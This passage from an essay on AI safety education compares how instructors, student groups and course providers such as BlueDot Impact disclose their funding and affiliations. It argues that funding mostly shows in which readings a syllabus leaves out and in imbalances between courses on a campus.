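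Disclosure varies a good deal among the people who teach, survey and write about these subjects.

| Who | Interest | What they disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Barak | Works at OpenAI | His job and how to complain, on the syllabus |
| Hirabayashi and colleagues | Two belong to AISST | Their affiliation and who commissioned the survey, on the first page |
| Nguyen | Co-leads a student safety group | Her role, at the end of the article |
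| Brown AI Safety Team | Wants to start students on safety careers | The focus and career aim, but no funder, in the course outline |
| BlueDot Impact | Offers a free course and career grants | Its alumni's employers, but not who pays, on the course page |

BlueDot's list of employers includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). An applicant can see where the free course might lead, but would have to look elsewhere to find out who funds it. BlueDot could fix that by adding a sentence that names the main funders, and student groups could easily do the same in their syllabuses.

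### Who paid and whether the teaching is right

Sætra and Danaher's advice to evaluate a risk separately from the politics around it also applies to a course and its funders. The three pages on loss of control that AISST assigned would be no more or less accurate if a charity that works on biased lending had funded the course. If Barak tells a class that one of OpenAI's safety methods works, students should ask for a test by someone outside the company, because the result would matter more than who pays him.

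Money is more likely to affect what a course leaves out. Every reading on a list can be sound even if the list presents only one side, and the teacher may not notice the omission because it matches what colleagues and funders already believe. A student can check for this without knowing who funded the course. In week 6, Abungu asks how much evidence should be enough to justify stricter rules, and the required reading includes Casper and colleagues' argument against waiting for too much evidence. The statement they criticise, by Bommasani and colleagues, isn't on that week's list, and adding it would improve the class regardless of who funded the seminar.

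Checking one syllabus at a time would still miss an imbalance between courses. Suppose a donor pays for ten excellent reading groups on weapons uplift and nobody pays for one on discrimination. Each group could assign the best critics of its own position, and students on that campus would still hear far more about weapons. Someone would have to compare grants and clubs across the university to find the imbalance, including clubs that never started because they lacked funding.
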